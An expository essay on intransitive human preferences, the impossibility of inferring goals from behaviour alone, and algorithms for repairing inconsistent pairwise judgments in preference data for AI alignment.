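Psychologists call preferences intransitive if someone prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. The best-known evidence that people can have such preferences, rather than just make mistakes, comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). Tversky describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, she chooses the one with the higher score. Otherwise she chooses the one with more experience. Suppose three applicants have IQ scores of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. She chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Like the arbitrator who applied two criteria in turn, she produces a cycle without making a mistake.

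Tversky designed five gambles to bring out this kind of rule. The first offered a 7/24 chance of \$5.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of \$4.00. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected some people to compare neighbouring gambles by their prizes, but the first and last by their chances.

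Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each made all ten comparisons 20 times, with other gambles mixed in. He counted a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had cycles, and five of the violations were significant in his statistical test. One participant chose gamble 1 over 2 in 75% of trials, 2 over 3 in 85%, 3 over 4 in 80% and 4 over 5 in 85%, but chose 1 over 5 in only 15%.

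None of this shows that he ever held a cyclic preference at any one moment. Jim's adviser has a majority cycle too. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a model in which a person always has some strict ranking but may have a different one each time she answers. Let $P_{AB}$ be the probability that she chooses A over B. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, so A must beat C at least as often as the first two preferences occur together. This gives the triangle inequality

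$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1.$$

The adviser only just satisfies the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. To satisfy it, someone who chose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. For up to five options, choice probabilities fit the model if and only if they satisfy every inequality of this form.

Tversky's participant chose gamble 1 over 4 in 45% of trials, so gambles 1, 4 and 5 give 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit. But with 20 trials per pair, chance can shift these proportions considerably, and a test of all his choices together gave a p-value of 0.34. Although Tversky had selected all eight participants for their tendency towards cycles, only one clearly broke an inequality, and another was borderline. Four more broke at least one, but not clearly.

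Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 resulting tests, two found a significant violation, both for the same student. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three. The researchers also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices across people, and found four significant violations. Their test is fairly sensitive. In simulations based on 1,000 random patterns of choice that break the inequalities, it detected 77%.

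Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak, but he objects that averages can hide them. For example, someone might compare A, B and C in 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she has the opposite cycle. Then $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are 0.66 and $P_{AC}$ is 0.34, so $P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC}$ is 0.98 and she passes the test, even though every round contains a cycle. To detect this, a researcher has to keep each round's answers together and look at the patterns.

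Birnbaum also questions the assumption that answers in different rounds are independent. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds close together in time resembled each other more than distant ones, as we would expect if preferences drift. One student who passed the test of Regenwetter and colleagues gave the same cycle among four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds, though Birnbaum notes that this could be chance. In an earlier study of 327 people, he and Gutierrez asked every question twice. The estimated slip rates ranged from 4% to 13% across questions, and only about 1% of people seemed to have a true cycle among the three gambles they analysed.

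The latest reanalysis is more favourable to Tversky. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compared how well different models explain the choices of his eight participants. Models that produce majority cycles had the most support for six of them, and for three there was strong evidence against any mixture of strict rankings. In the replications they review, this was true of about a quarter of participants. For most of the six, the best model was one in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, rather than Tversky's threshold rule.

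Estimates of how many people have real preference cycles range from about 1% to about a quarter, and they rest on different samples and different assumptions about noise. The higher figure may also include people who were forced to choose between options they could not rank, since their choices may also fail to fit a mixture of strict rankings. I expect most cycles in ordinary rating data to be noise, but a learner that treats all of them as noise will probably be wrong about some people.

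A stable cycle may or may not be an error. In a second experiment, Tversky's participants chose between college applicants, and again none of them noticed that their choices were intransitive. When one of them saw his own cycles, he said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the threshold rule to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose. No repair of his data can respect both opinions, because the rule he accepted produces the cycles he rejected.

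### Why behaviour does not separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data about people's choices cannot fully solve this problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents her goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her policy $\pi$ lists what she does in every possible situation, so $\pi = p(R)$. The learner is given $\pi$ and must infer $R$.

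Their theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ for every reward function. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour can't rule out any reward function unless we assume something about how she plans.

Consider someone who always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

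| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| She wants coffee and always gets it wrong | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| She has no goals here | 0 | 0 | Takes tea out of habit |

A robot that believed the second explanation would bring her coffee. Adding noise does not help. In the usual formula for noisy choice, she picks tea with probability

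$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_{\text{tea}}-u_{\text{coffee}})}},$$

where $u$ is the value of each drink and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better one. With $\beta = 2$ and tea worth 1 more than coffee, the probability is 88%. With $\beta = -2$ and tea worth 1 less, it is also 88%. We could watch her for years without learning which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one either, perverse as it seems. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to a program for $p$ and $R$ turns it into a program for $-p$ and $-R$, which describes a person with the opposite goals who pursues them backwards. The two explanations are therefore almost equally simple.

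Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. Any explanation determines the person's policy, since running the planner $p$ on the reward $R$ produces it. A few more instructions turn that policy into an explanation in which she has no goals, or one in which her only goal is to do exactly what she does. These explanations are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest one.

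How many instructions an explanation takes depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation takes a single symbol. The proofs assume a language in which operations like changing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would consider reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias in each situation. The result about opposite goals does not depend on this claim, and it seems to me the more serious of the two, because a system that pursued the opposite of what someone wants could do a lot of harm. Penalising explanations that take long to run does not remove the absurd ones.

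The same symmetry appears in Birnbaum's method for estimating slips. Suppose a fraction $q$ of people prefer the safer of two gambles and everyone slips with probability $e$. The chance that someone picks the safer gamble twice is

$$q(1-e)^2 + (1-q)e^2.$$

If we replace $q$ with $1-q$ and $e$ with $1-e$, the value stays the same. Data suggesting that most people prefer the safer gamble and slip 10% of the time would fit equally well if most preferred the riskier one and slipped 90% of the time. Birnbaum gets a single answer by requiring $e$ to be below one half, an assumption that few people would object to but that does not come from the choices.

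### What assumptions and extra evidence can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting rationally and which goals are plausible. They point out that people judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Assuming that people get what they want more often than not is enough to settle the case of the tea drinker, but not the case of the employer with the 3-point threshold, since sensible people could disagree about whether she is making a mistake.

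People often disagree about whether a violation is an error. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A conclusion that depends on a normative assumption will persuade only people who accept that assumption.

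Another reply is that psychologists already know many of the mistakes people make. For example, if an experimenter first brings up the last digits of people's social security numbers, those digits affect how much they bid for goods. A learner could correct for this effect, known as anchoring, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that it would need to know how strong the effect is for each person and product. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Experiments can measure how much the digits change the bids, but the learner must again assume that the digits shouldn't matter, though this assumption is easy to accept.

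*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that any list of known biases may leave out important ones. It suggests starting from resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A learner would then expect mistakes where a decision is complicated or rushed, and give more weight to choices that people thought about for longer. This could rule out the explanation that the tea drinker always chooses wrongly, because reliably choosing the worse drink saves no effort. Resource rationality is a much more informative assumption than simplicity and can guide predictions about new mistakes, but it may be wrong about some people.

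Evidence about how a person decides can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls against Bob, who is acting very confident, when she could have folded. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. These goals are opposites, but she acts rationally and calls in either case. If Alice were a program, we could read the code and see whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. For a human, we would first have to know which brain activity represents that chance.

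We could also ask the person whether her violation was an error. In practice this is usually the best thing to do, and it would probably settle the case of Jim's adviser quickly. But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem covers what people say about themselves too. Their answers help only if we assume that they are mostly honest and understand their own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their values change with the order of the questions.

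Few researchers will worry that their raters want the opposite of everything they choose, so in practice the theorem matters more for choices with several reasonable explanations. It shows that the data alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. When developers settle on one, it is better to state the assumption they used than to present the result as a finding from the data.

### Whether incomparable options should stay unranked

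Forcing an answer about incomparable options may create an error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who has to choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have good reasons for each choice and no way to weigh them against each other. They cite experiments showing that people's preferences do have such gaps, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

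We could give each country two scores instead of one. Suppose the first country scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and the second scores 1 and 8. If a country ranks above another only when it scores at least as high on both scales and higher on one, these two are unranked. Raising the first country's security from 2 to 3 improves it but still leaves the two unranked. A single number per country can't represent this, because if the two original countries had the same number, the improved version of the first would rank above the second.

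This is part of a broader criticism of preferences as the basis of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference shows which option someone favours but not why. People form preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and a system without information about these will often guess wrongly about new situations. They would rather align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected agree on these standards. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

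Wang is concerned with systems that act on people's behalf. An AI agent that gives every option a single score can represent one option as better than another, or two as tied, but it cannot represent a hard choice. Listing every option that no other option beats on all scales does not solve this. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be listed, because the cake is better as a snack, yet nobody finds that choice hard. The list can still be useful if people make the final decision. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, discarded those that were worse than another rule in every respect, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

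There is also a case for making people rank the options. A system often has to act, and without a ranking it will choose in some other way that may be harder to inspect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a utility function is useful because it is compact, while a long list of comparisons is bulky and little help in ranking new options. Keeping several scores can also leave almost all pairs of options unranked. If two options are scored at random on five independent scales, one beats the other on all five only about 6% of the time.

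Forced answers can also carry information. If someone chooses A over B in 14 of 20 trials, she probably leans towards A, even if she would have ticked "no preference" every time. Paid raters might also tick that box to save effort. Some philosophers believe that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. If they are right, a forced answer is a guess about which option is actually better, and many guesses together may be informative. Wang rejects this view but notes that it has defenders.

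I think it is better to record "no preference" as a separate answer and to force a choice only when the system has to act. A developer can ignore these answers later, but can't tell from forced choices alone which ones were arbitrary. When the system does have to act, an arbitrary pick is fine for minor decisions, such as Wang's example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. For something like the student's choice, the system should hand the decision back to the person. Whether gaps in an AI system's own preferences would make it safer is a separate question, discussed later.

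### What faster computation cannot supply

More computing power would not remove these difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even for a learner that knows everything a person would ever do and has unlimited computation, so it would still hold if P equalled NP. Even if an algorithm found a minimum repair quickly, the judgments it changed might not be the ones the rater got wrong, and other repairs might be equally small.

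More information can help where more computation cannot. If a rater slips 10% of the time, asking her each of the three questions twice more (six extra questions in total) and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 3% per question. Recording the wording and date of every comparison takes almost no effort during data collection, but no algorithm can recover them later if they weren't recorded.

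## Repairing one person's comparisons

If a developer treats a rater's contradictions as errors and cannot ask her again, the usual approach is a minimum repair. In the preference graph, this is a minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle.

Reversing these arrows works as well as deleting them. After the deletion, we can rank the options so that every remaining arrow points down the list. Each deleted arrow must point up, since otherwise we could have kept it, so reversing it makes it point down. Finding a minimum repair is therefore the same as finding a ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments.

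### The five repairs of the example

The rater who compared five answers preferred A to B and D; B to C, D and E; C to A, D and E; D to E; and E to A. Two of her cycles, A-B-C and A-D-E, share no judgments. Any repair must change at least one judgment in each cycle, so at least two in total.

There are nine ways to pick one judgment from each cycle. Four of them leave a third cycle, A-B-E, untouched. The other five leave no cycle at all, and each gives a different ranking:

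| Judgments changed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| C over A, E over A | A B C D E |
| B over C, E over A | C A B D E |
| A over B, E over A | B C A D E |
| A over B, D over E | B C E A D |
| A over B, A over D | B C D E A |

These rankings put A in every position from first to last, and the best answer could be A, B or C. If the developer collected the judgments to find out how good answer A is, a minimum repair does not settle the question. Many programs return just one ranking, and the choice may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the options in the file.

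If the rater also recorded how sure she was of each judgment, the developer can minimise the total confidence of the changed judgments instead of their number. Suppose she was half as sure about E over A as about everything else. The last two repairs in the table keep that judgment, so the judgments they change have a higher total confidence than those changed by the other three, and the developer can rule them out. The remaining three still allow A to come first, second or third.

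### Why minimum repair is hard

Richard Karp included minimum repair in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest group of people in a network such that every friendship involves at least one of them. We create two options for each person, "in" and "out", with an arrow from in to out. For each friendship, we add an arrow from each friend's "out" to the other's "in". If Ann and Ben are friends, this gives a cycle from Ann-in to Ann-out to Ben-in to Ben-out and back to Ann-in.

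Removing Ann's own arrow, from Ann-in to Ann-out, breaks every cycle that passes through her. Removing an arrow between two people never does better, because any cycle that goes from Ann-out to Ben-in has to continue along Ben's own arrow, and we could remove Ben's arrow instead. A minimum repair therefore has exactly as many arrows as the smallest vertex cover has people.

Most pairs of options in Karp's graphs have no arrow between them, but a rater who compares every pair produces a tournament. Bang-Jensen and Thomassen conjectured in 1992 that minimum repair is NP-hard for tournaments too. Ailon, Charikar and Newman came close to proving it in 2005, with a reduction that uses random choices. Alon removed the randomness a year later in *Ranking tournaments*, which proved the conjecture. Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo independently found a similar proof in *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem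 is NP-hard for Tournaments* (2007).

Both proofs turn an arbitrary graph into a tournament. They replace each option with a large group of copies, and each arrow with arrows from every copy of one option to every copy of the other. They fill in the missing comparisons with a pattern so irregular that every ranking agrees with about half of it. This filler adds nearly the same number of contradictions to every ranking, so the number of arrows removed by a minimum repair of the original graph can be calculated from the best ranking of the tournament.

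The groups must be so large that small differences in how well rankings fit the filler cannot outweigh a single original arrow. The formula that Charbit and colleagues use turns a graph of ten options into a tournament of about ten billion.

For graphs with missing comparisons, even rough repairs are hard to guarantee. It is NP-hard to distinguish data sets where some ranking agrees with at least 99% of the judgments from those where no ranking agrees with more than 51%, and the same is true for any margin smaller than 1%. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra showed this in 2008, and *Beating the Random Ordering Is Hard* (Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues, 2011) extended the result to many other ordering problems.

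Either a given ranking or its reverse always agrees with at least half the judgments, so reaching half is easy. In the worst case, a fast algorithm can guarantee hardly more than that, even when some ranking agrees with 99% of them. The result also rules out fast algorithms with any constant approximation ratio for the minimum repair. A minimum repair changes at most 1% of the judgments in the first kind of data set and at least 49% in the second, so an algorithm with a ratio below 49 could distinguish them. With smaller margins, the same argument rules out larger ratios.

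These bounds assumed the Unique Games Conjecture. Without it, the strongest comparable result was Bhangale and Khot's (2022) proof that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than two thirds of the largest possible number of consistent judgments. Now that the conjecture has been proved, the stronger bounds assume only that P ≠ NP.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a direct proof, separate from the proof of the conjecture, that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant ratio for deleting the fewest points from a graph to break all its cycles. Karp's method of splitting each point into "in" and "out" turns that problem into minimum repair without changing the size of the answer, so this gives a second proof of the bound on ratios for minimum repair. The best guaranteed ratio known for either problem is still Seymour's, about $\log n \log\log n$.

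### Finding an exact minimum

For up to about thirty options, none of this prevents an exact answer, because we can build the best ranking of a large set from those of smaller sets, as mentioned earlier. Let $C(S)$ be the smallest number of judgments that any ranking of the set $S$ contradicts. Some option $v$ has to come last in $S$, and putting it there contradicts every judgment in which $v$ beat another member of $S$. So

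$$C(S) = \min_{v \in S}\left[\, C(S \setminus \{v\}) + \text{number of options in } S \text{ that } v \text{ beat} \,\right].$$

The computer works through the sets from smallest to largest and stores one number for each. In the last step of the example, it considers each of the five answers for last place:

| Last answer | Cost of ranking the other four | Judgments it won | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
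| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The minimum is 2, with A, D or E in last place, which agrees with the five repairs found earlier.

For twenty options, the whole calculation takes about 10.5 million steps and runs in a fraction of a second. For thirty options, it takes 16 billion steps and a table with a billion entries, which a large server can handle.

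A repair can treat each strongly connected component separately, so its difficulty depends mainly on the size of the largest one. Chatbot raters compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt forms a separate graph. For 10,000 prompts with five answers each, a program that tries all 120 rankings for every prompt checks only 1.2 million rankings. The NP-hardness of minimum repair therefore has no practical effect on this kind of data, but it matters when someone wants to rank hundreds of options in a single list.

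Integer programming can sometimes handle such lists. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each pair of options, recording which one ranks higher, and two conditions for each group of three, ruling out the two possible cycles. These conditions also rule out longer cycles. If a complete set of pairwise orderings contains a longer cycle, the ordering of any two options on it that aren't neighbours completes a shorter cycle, and repeating this step leads to a cycle of three. For 100 options, the program has 4,950 variables and 323,400 conditions.

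A solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program that is easy to solve. The program's optimum is a lower bound on the size of any repair. If a known ranking contradicts exactly that many judgments, that ranking is optimal. Otherwise the solver fixes some variable to yes, then to no, and repeats the process in each case. When a rater is mostly consistent, the lower bound tends to be close to the size of the smallest repair and the solver has few cases to explore, but neither is guaranteed.

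In the example, the lower bound came from a simpler argument, that the two cycles have no judgment in common. This argument can't always prove that a repair is the smallest possible, because the smallest repair can be larger than the largest collection of separate cycles. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) studies the tournaments in which the two numbers are equal for any whole-number weights on the judgments. It gives polynomial-time algorithms that find both the minimum repair and the matching cycles in these tournaments. Earlier work had described the structure of these tournaments, but its proof did not provide such algorithms.

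### When few judgments are wrong

Another approach relies on a careful rater making few mistakes. Suppose we want to repair a tournament by changing at most $k$ judgments. Two rules shrink the problem before any search begins.

The first rule is to set aside any option that lies on no cycle of three. Every option that beat it can go above it and every option it beat can go below, without adding any contradictions. The second rule is to reverse any judgment that lies on more than $k$ cycles of three. These cycles share only that judgment, so a repair that kept it would need more than $k$ changes, at least one in each cycle.

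After both rules have been applied, every remaining option lies on a cycle of three, and every such cycle contains at least one of the changed judgments. There are at most $k$ changed judgments, and each compares two options and forms cycles of three with at most $k$ others, so at most $k(k+2)$ options remain. With $k = 10$, the limit is 120 options, whether the rater started with 200 or 20,000.

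Karpinski and Schudy (2010), in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, combine a similar reduction with a restricted version of the table of sets. They first sort the options by their number of wins. From the contradictions in this ranking, they calculate how far each option could be from its place in a best ranking. The table then needs only the sets that are compatible with these ranges. If a minimum repair changes $k$ judgments, the running time is

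$$2^{O(\sqrt{k})} + n^{O(1)},$$

so the exponential part depends on the number of mistakes rather than the number of options. It stays polynomial as long as $k$ grows no faster than $(\log n)^2$.

The constants in the proof are large. If the first ranking contradicts 50 judgments, the proof allows for up to 121 options that could take the same place, and $2^{121}$ sets are far too many to store. The ranges may be much narrower on real data, so it makes sense to calculate them before giving up on an exact answer. Karpinski and Schudy also showed that, for weighted judgments, the exponent cannot grow more slowly than $\sqrt{k}$ if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis has been refuted, which removes the support for that limit, so faster algorithms may exist.

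### Sorting by random pivots

For longer lists, Ailon, Charikar and Newman proposed a method that takes only a few lines of code. It picks an option at random as the pivot, places everything that beat the pivot above it and everything that lost to it below, then repeats the process within each group. This is quicksort, a standard way of sorting numbers, applied to judgments that may be inconsistent.

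In the example, the result depends mostly on the first pivot:

| First pivot | Placed above | Placed below | Possible rankings | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, E | B, D | CEABD | 3 |
| B | A | C, D, E | ABCDE | 2 |
| C | B | A, D, E | BCADE, BCEAD, BCDEA | 2 |
| D | A, B, C | E | ABCDE, BCADE, CABDE | 2 |
| E | B, C, D | A | BCDEA | 2 |

The method's rankings contradict 2.2 judgments on average, and a run can produce any of the five minimum repairs. Since a run takes so little time, a program can repeat it and keep the best ranking.

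For any tournament, the method's expected number of contradictions is at most three times the minimum. *Ordering Tournaments*, a set of lecture notes from Northwestern University, gives a charging argument for this bound, which assigns each contradiction to something that also forces a contradiction in the best ordering. The method contradicts a judgment only when it places the losing option above the pivot and the winning option below it. These two options and the pivot form a cycle of three, so we can assign the contradiction to that cycle.

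Let $p$ be the probability that a given cycle of three causes a contradiction. While its members are in the same group, each is equally likely to be the pivot, so each of its three judgments is the contradicted one with probability $p/3$. The method can contradict a judgment only once, so these probabilities sum to at most 1 over the cycles that contain it. A minimum repair changes at least one judgment in every cycle. Its size is therefore at least the sum of $p/3$ over all cycles, which is a third of the expected number of contradictions.

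Sorting by number of wins is even simpler, and Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that the resulting ranking never contradicts more than five times the minimum number of judgments. In the example, B and C have three wins each, A has two, and D and E have one each. The ranking contradicts two, three or four judgments, depending on how we break the ties.

We can improve any of these rankings by taking out one option at a time and putting it back wherever it causes the fewest contradictions, until no move reduces the number of contradictions. According to *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006), the statisticians Slater and Alway were already combining this method with sorting by wins in 1961.

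### Why complete comparisons are easier

Two good rankings of the same tournament must be similar, which is not true of arbitrary graphs. Whenever two rankings disagree about a pair, the rater's judgment on that pair contradicts one of them, so the number of such pairs is at most the sum of their contradictions. In the example, ABCDE and BCDEA contradict two judgments each, and they disagree about four pairs, the most this allows. Four is a large share of the ten pairs here, but 1,000 options would have 499,500 pairs.

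The number of wrong judgments also limits how far a repaired ranking can be from the rater's true ranking. Suppose the rater got $k$ judgments wrong. The true ranking then contradicts $k$ judgments, and a minimum repair contradicts at most $k$, so the two rankings disagree about at most $2k$ pairs. For a repair with approximation ratio $r$, the limit is $(1+r)k$. Random pivots have an expected ratio of 3, so using them instead of an exact algorithm raises the limit from $2k$ to $4k$ in expectation. That increase is modest given that random pivots make it possible to rank thousands of options, and asking the rater to take more care could easily reduce $k$ enough to offset it.

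When comparisons are missing, two completely different rankings can both fit the data well. If a rater has compared 1,000 options in 500 separate pairs, each judgment fixes the order of only one pair, so two rankings can agree with all her judgments and disagree about nearly all the other pairs. Even if an algorithm starts from a fairly good ranking, the best one may therefore not be nearby.

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy used the similarity of good rankings to build an approximation scheme for tournaments. Their algorithm starts from a ranking whose number of contradicted comparisons is within a constant factor of the minimum, and improves it by moving one option at a time. It then divides the list at a random point near the middle and keeps dividing the parts in the same way. For every block, it compares two candidate rankings. One joins the rankings of the block's two parts. The other comes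 from an older method that re-ranks the whole block by sampling, with an error of up to a small fraction of the block's pairs.

Each candidate works where the other fails. If even the best ranking of a block contradicts a large share of the judgments about it, the sampling error is small by comparison. If the best ranking contradicts few judgments, the current ranking must be close to it, so dividing the block puts few options in the wrong half. Even a misplaced option that belongs far away adds few contradictions. No single move improves either the current ranking or the best one, so such an option must have won and lost about equally often against the options between its two positions.

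The running time is about

$$n^6/\varepsilon + 2^{2^{1/\varepsilon}}\, n^4$$

for a margin of $\varepsilon$, leaving out some smaller factors in the exponents. With a margin of 10%, the second term contains $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. The scheme therefore shows that tournaments have no barrier like the one for arbitrary graphs, but nobody could run it with that guarantee. With a small change, it also covers Kemeny rankings, which combine the rankings of several people.

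Tournaments have an approximation scheme even though the hardness proofs turn arbitrary graphs into tournaments. Both results hold because every ranking contradicts about half of the filler that the proofs add, which makes a minimum repair of the constructed tournament huge. An answer within 1% of that minimum can be off by much more than everything the original graph contributes. Alon's proof shows how precise an answer must be for the problem to become hard. For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, finding the size of a minimum repair to within $\varepsilon n^2$ judgments takes polynomial time, but finding it to within $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ is NP-hard.

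Filling in missing comparisons with guesses would therefore not help a developer with sparse data. It would produce a tournament that is easy to repair approximately, but the approximation could ignore most of the rater's own answers.

### Recovering a ranking from random slips

The limit of $2k$ holds for any pattern of mistakes. Random mistakes do much less harm, because they rarely point in the same direction. In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) assume that a rater with a true ranking compares every pair once and gets each comparison right with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$, independently of the others. If this probability is the same for every pair, a ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments is also the most likely true ranking.

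A ranking that differs from the true one on $d$ pairs can fit her comparisons at least as well as the true ranking only if she got at least half of those $d$ comparisons wrong, which has probability at most $e^{-2d\gamma^2}$. With a slip rate of 10%, $\gamma$ is 0.4, and for $d = 50$ the probability is about one in nine million. There are many rankings at each distance, so Braverman and Mossel also had to count them. They found that, with high probability, the options in a best ranking are on average within a constant number of places of their true positions, however long the list is. The largest error grows only in proportion to $\log n$.

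Small errors are unavoidable. If two options are neighbours in the true ranking, swapping them doesn't change the order of any other pair, so the rater's one direct comparison is the only evidence about which is better. At a slip rate of 10%, she gets about one in ten of these comparisons wrong.

Because no option moves far, the search for the best ranking can skip most rankings. Braverman and Mossel add the options one at a time. After each addition, they use a table of sets like the one described earlier to find the best ranking among those in which no option shifts by more than about $\log n$ places. If the largest shift is $s$, this takes about $n^2 \cdot 2^{6s}$ steps, which is polynomial when $s$ is proportional to $\log n$. The problem is NP-hard in general, but this method solves it in polynomial time on almost all data of this kind.

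The exponent is very large, however. It grows as $\gamma^{-4}$, and the constants in the proof put it in the millions even for a slip rate of 10%. A later version, Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, improves the dependence to roughly $\gamma^{-3}$. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives a practical alternative that sorts in about $n^2 \log\log n$ steps. It gives up a little accuracy and does not need every comparison. For $N$ comparisons of random pairs, the largest error in position is at most about

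$$\frac{n^2}{N}\,\log n\,\log\log n,$$

so twice as many comparisons halve the bound. The analysis assumes that every pair is equally easy to judge.

That assumption is doubtful for people, who make more mistakes when two options are close. Braverman and Mossel let the slip rate vary, but it must stay below some limit under one half. If a rater has no preference between two options, her answer is a coin flip and this condition fails. Her slips are also not independent if her standards drift during a session or she misunderstands a criterion, because she then repeats the same mistake.

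With only five answers, we can calculate the probability of each ranking given the judgments under this model. Suppose all 120 rankings are equally likely beforehand and the slip rate is 10%. Each additional judgment that a ranking contradicts makes that ranking nine times less likely. The five minimum repairs have a combined probability of 71%, or about 14% each. Across all 120 rankings, the probability of coming first is 53% for B, 26% for C and 20% for A.

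Answer A has exactly a 20% chance of being in each of the five positions, whatever the slip rate. This is because each position of A allows 24 rankings, and the rankings contradict her judgments equally often for every position: one contradicts two judgments, three contradict three, five contradict four, and so on. Her ten judgments therefore provide no information about A's position, although four of them are about A. They do provide good evidence that B is better than D or E.

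A learner that used one minimum repair would lose this distinction. Keeping the probabilities avoids this and, for up to about thirty options, takes little more computation than finding the repair, because the learner can use the same table of sets to add up the probabilities of rankings instead of searching for the smallest number of contradictions.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A developer who has not yet collected the data can often avoid the hard cases. If the options come in small groups, such as several answers to one prompt, the best protection is for a rater to compare every pair within a group. Exact repair is then fast, and the limit of $2k$ applies, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. A budget of 10,000 judgments covers 1,000 prompts with five answers each, or 10,000 prompts with two. The second plan covers more subjects but cannot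 reveal contradictions.

Repairing small groups does not always make the whole data set coherent, because a cycle can run through several overlapping groups. A rater might prefer A to B in one group, B to C in a second and C to A in a third, even though each group is consistent by itself. To find such cycles, the developer has to test the combined graph, and repairing it may again mean solving a hard problem with missing comparisons.

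A long list has too many pairs for a rater to compare them all. The pivot method can instead be run live, so that she makes only the comparisons needed at each step. For 1,000 options, a mostly consistent rater would make about 11,000 comparisons instead of 499,500. If her answers to the remaining pairs were also fixed in advance, the expected number of contradictions between the ranking and her answers to all pairs would still be at most three times the minimum for any ranking.

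But these 11,000 answers can never contradict one another. The method places each option on the side of the pivot that the rater chose, so the final ranking would agree with all her answers even if she had flipped coins. If she makes a mistake when comparing an option with the first pivot, the option ends up in the wrong part of the list, and no later answer can move it back.

Repeating questions reduces this risk. If the rater slips 10% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong about 0.9% of the time. Asking each question five times brings the total to 55,000 answers, about a ninth of the number needed to compare every pair once. Braverman and Mossel note that repeating each comparison about $\log n$ times is enough to recover the true order with high probability, which takes about $n \log^2 n$ questions, and that more refined methods need only about $n \log n$. Repetition works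 only if her slips are independent. A rater who remembers her earlier answer, or who misreads the same sentence again, will repeat the mistake.

When the rater can answer only a few more questions, the most useful ones are about pairs that the best rankings order differently. In the example, three of the five minimum repairs put B above A and two put A above B, so that pair is worth asking about again. If she now prefers B, she has given one answer each way, and three minimum repairs remain, all with B first and C second. If she prefers A again, two remain, one with A first and the other with C first. Asking once more about A and C would then settle which ranking contradicts the fewest of her answers.

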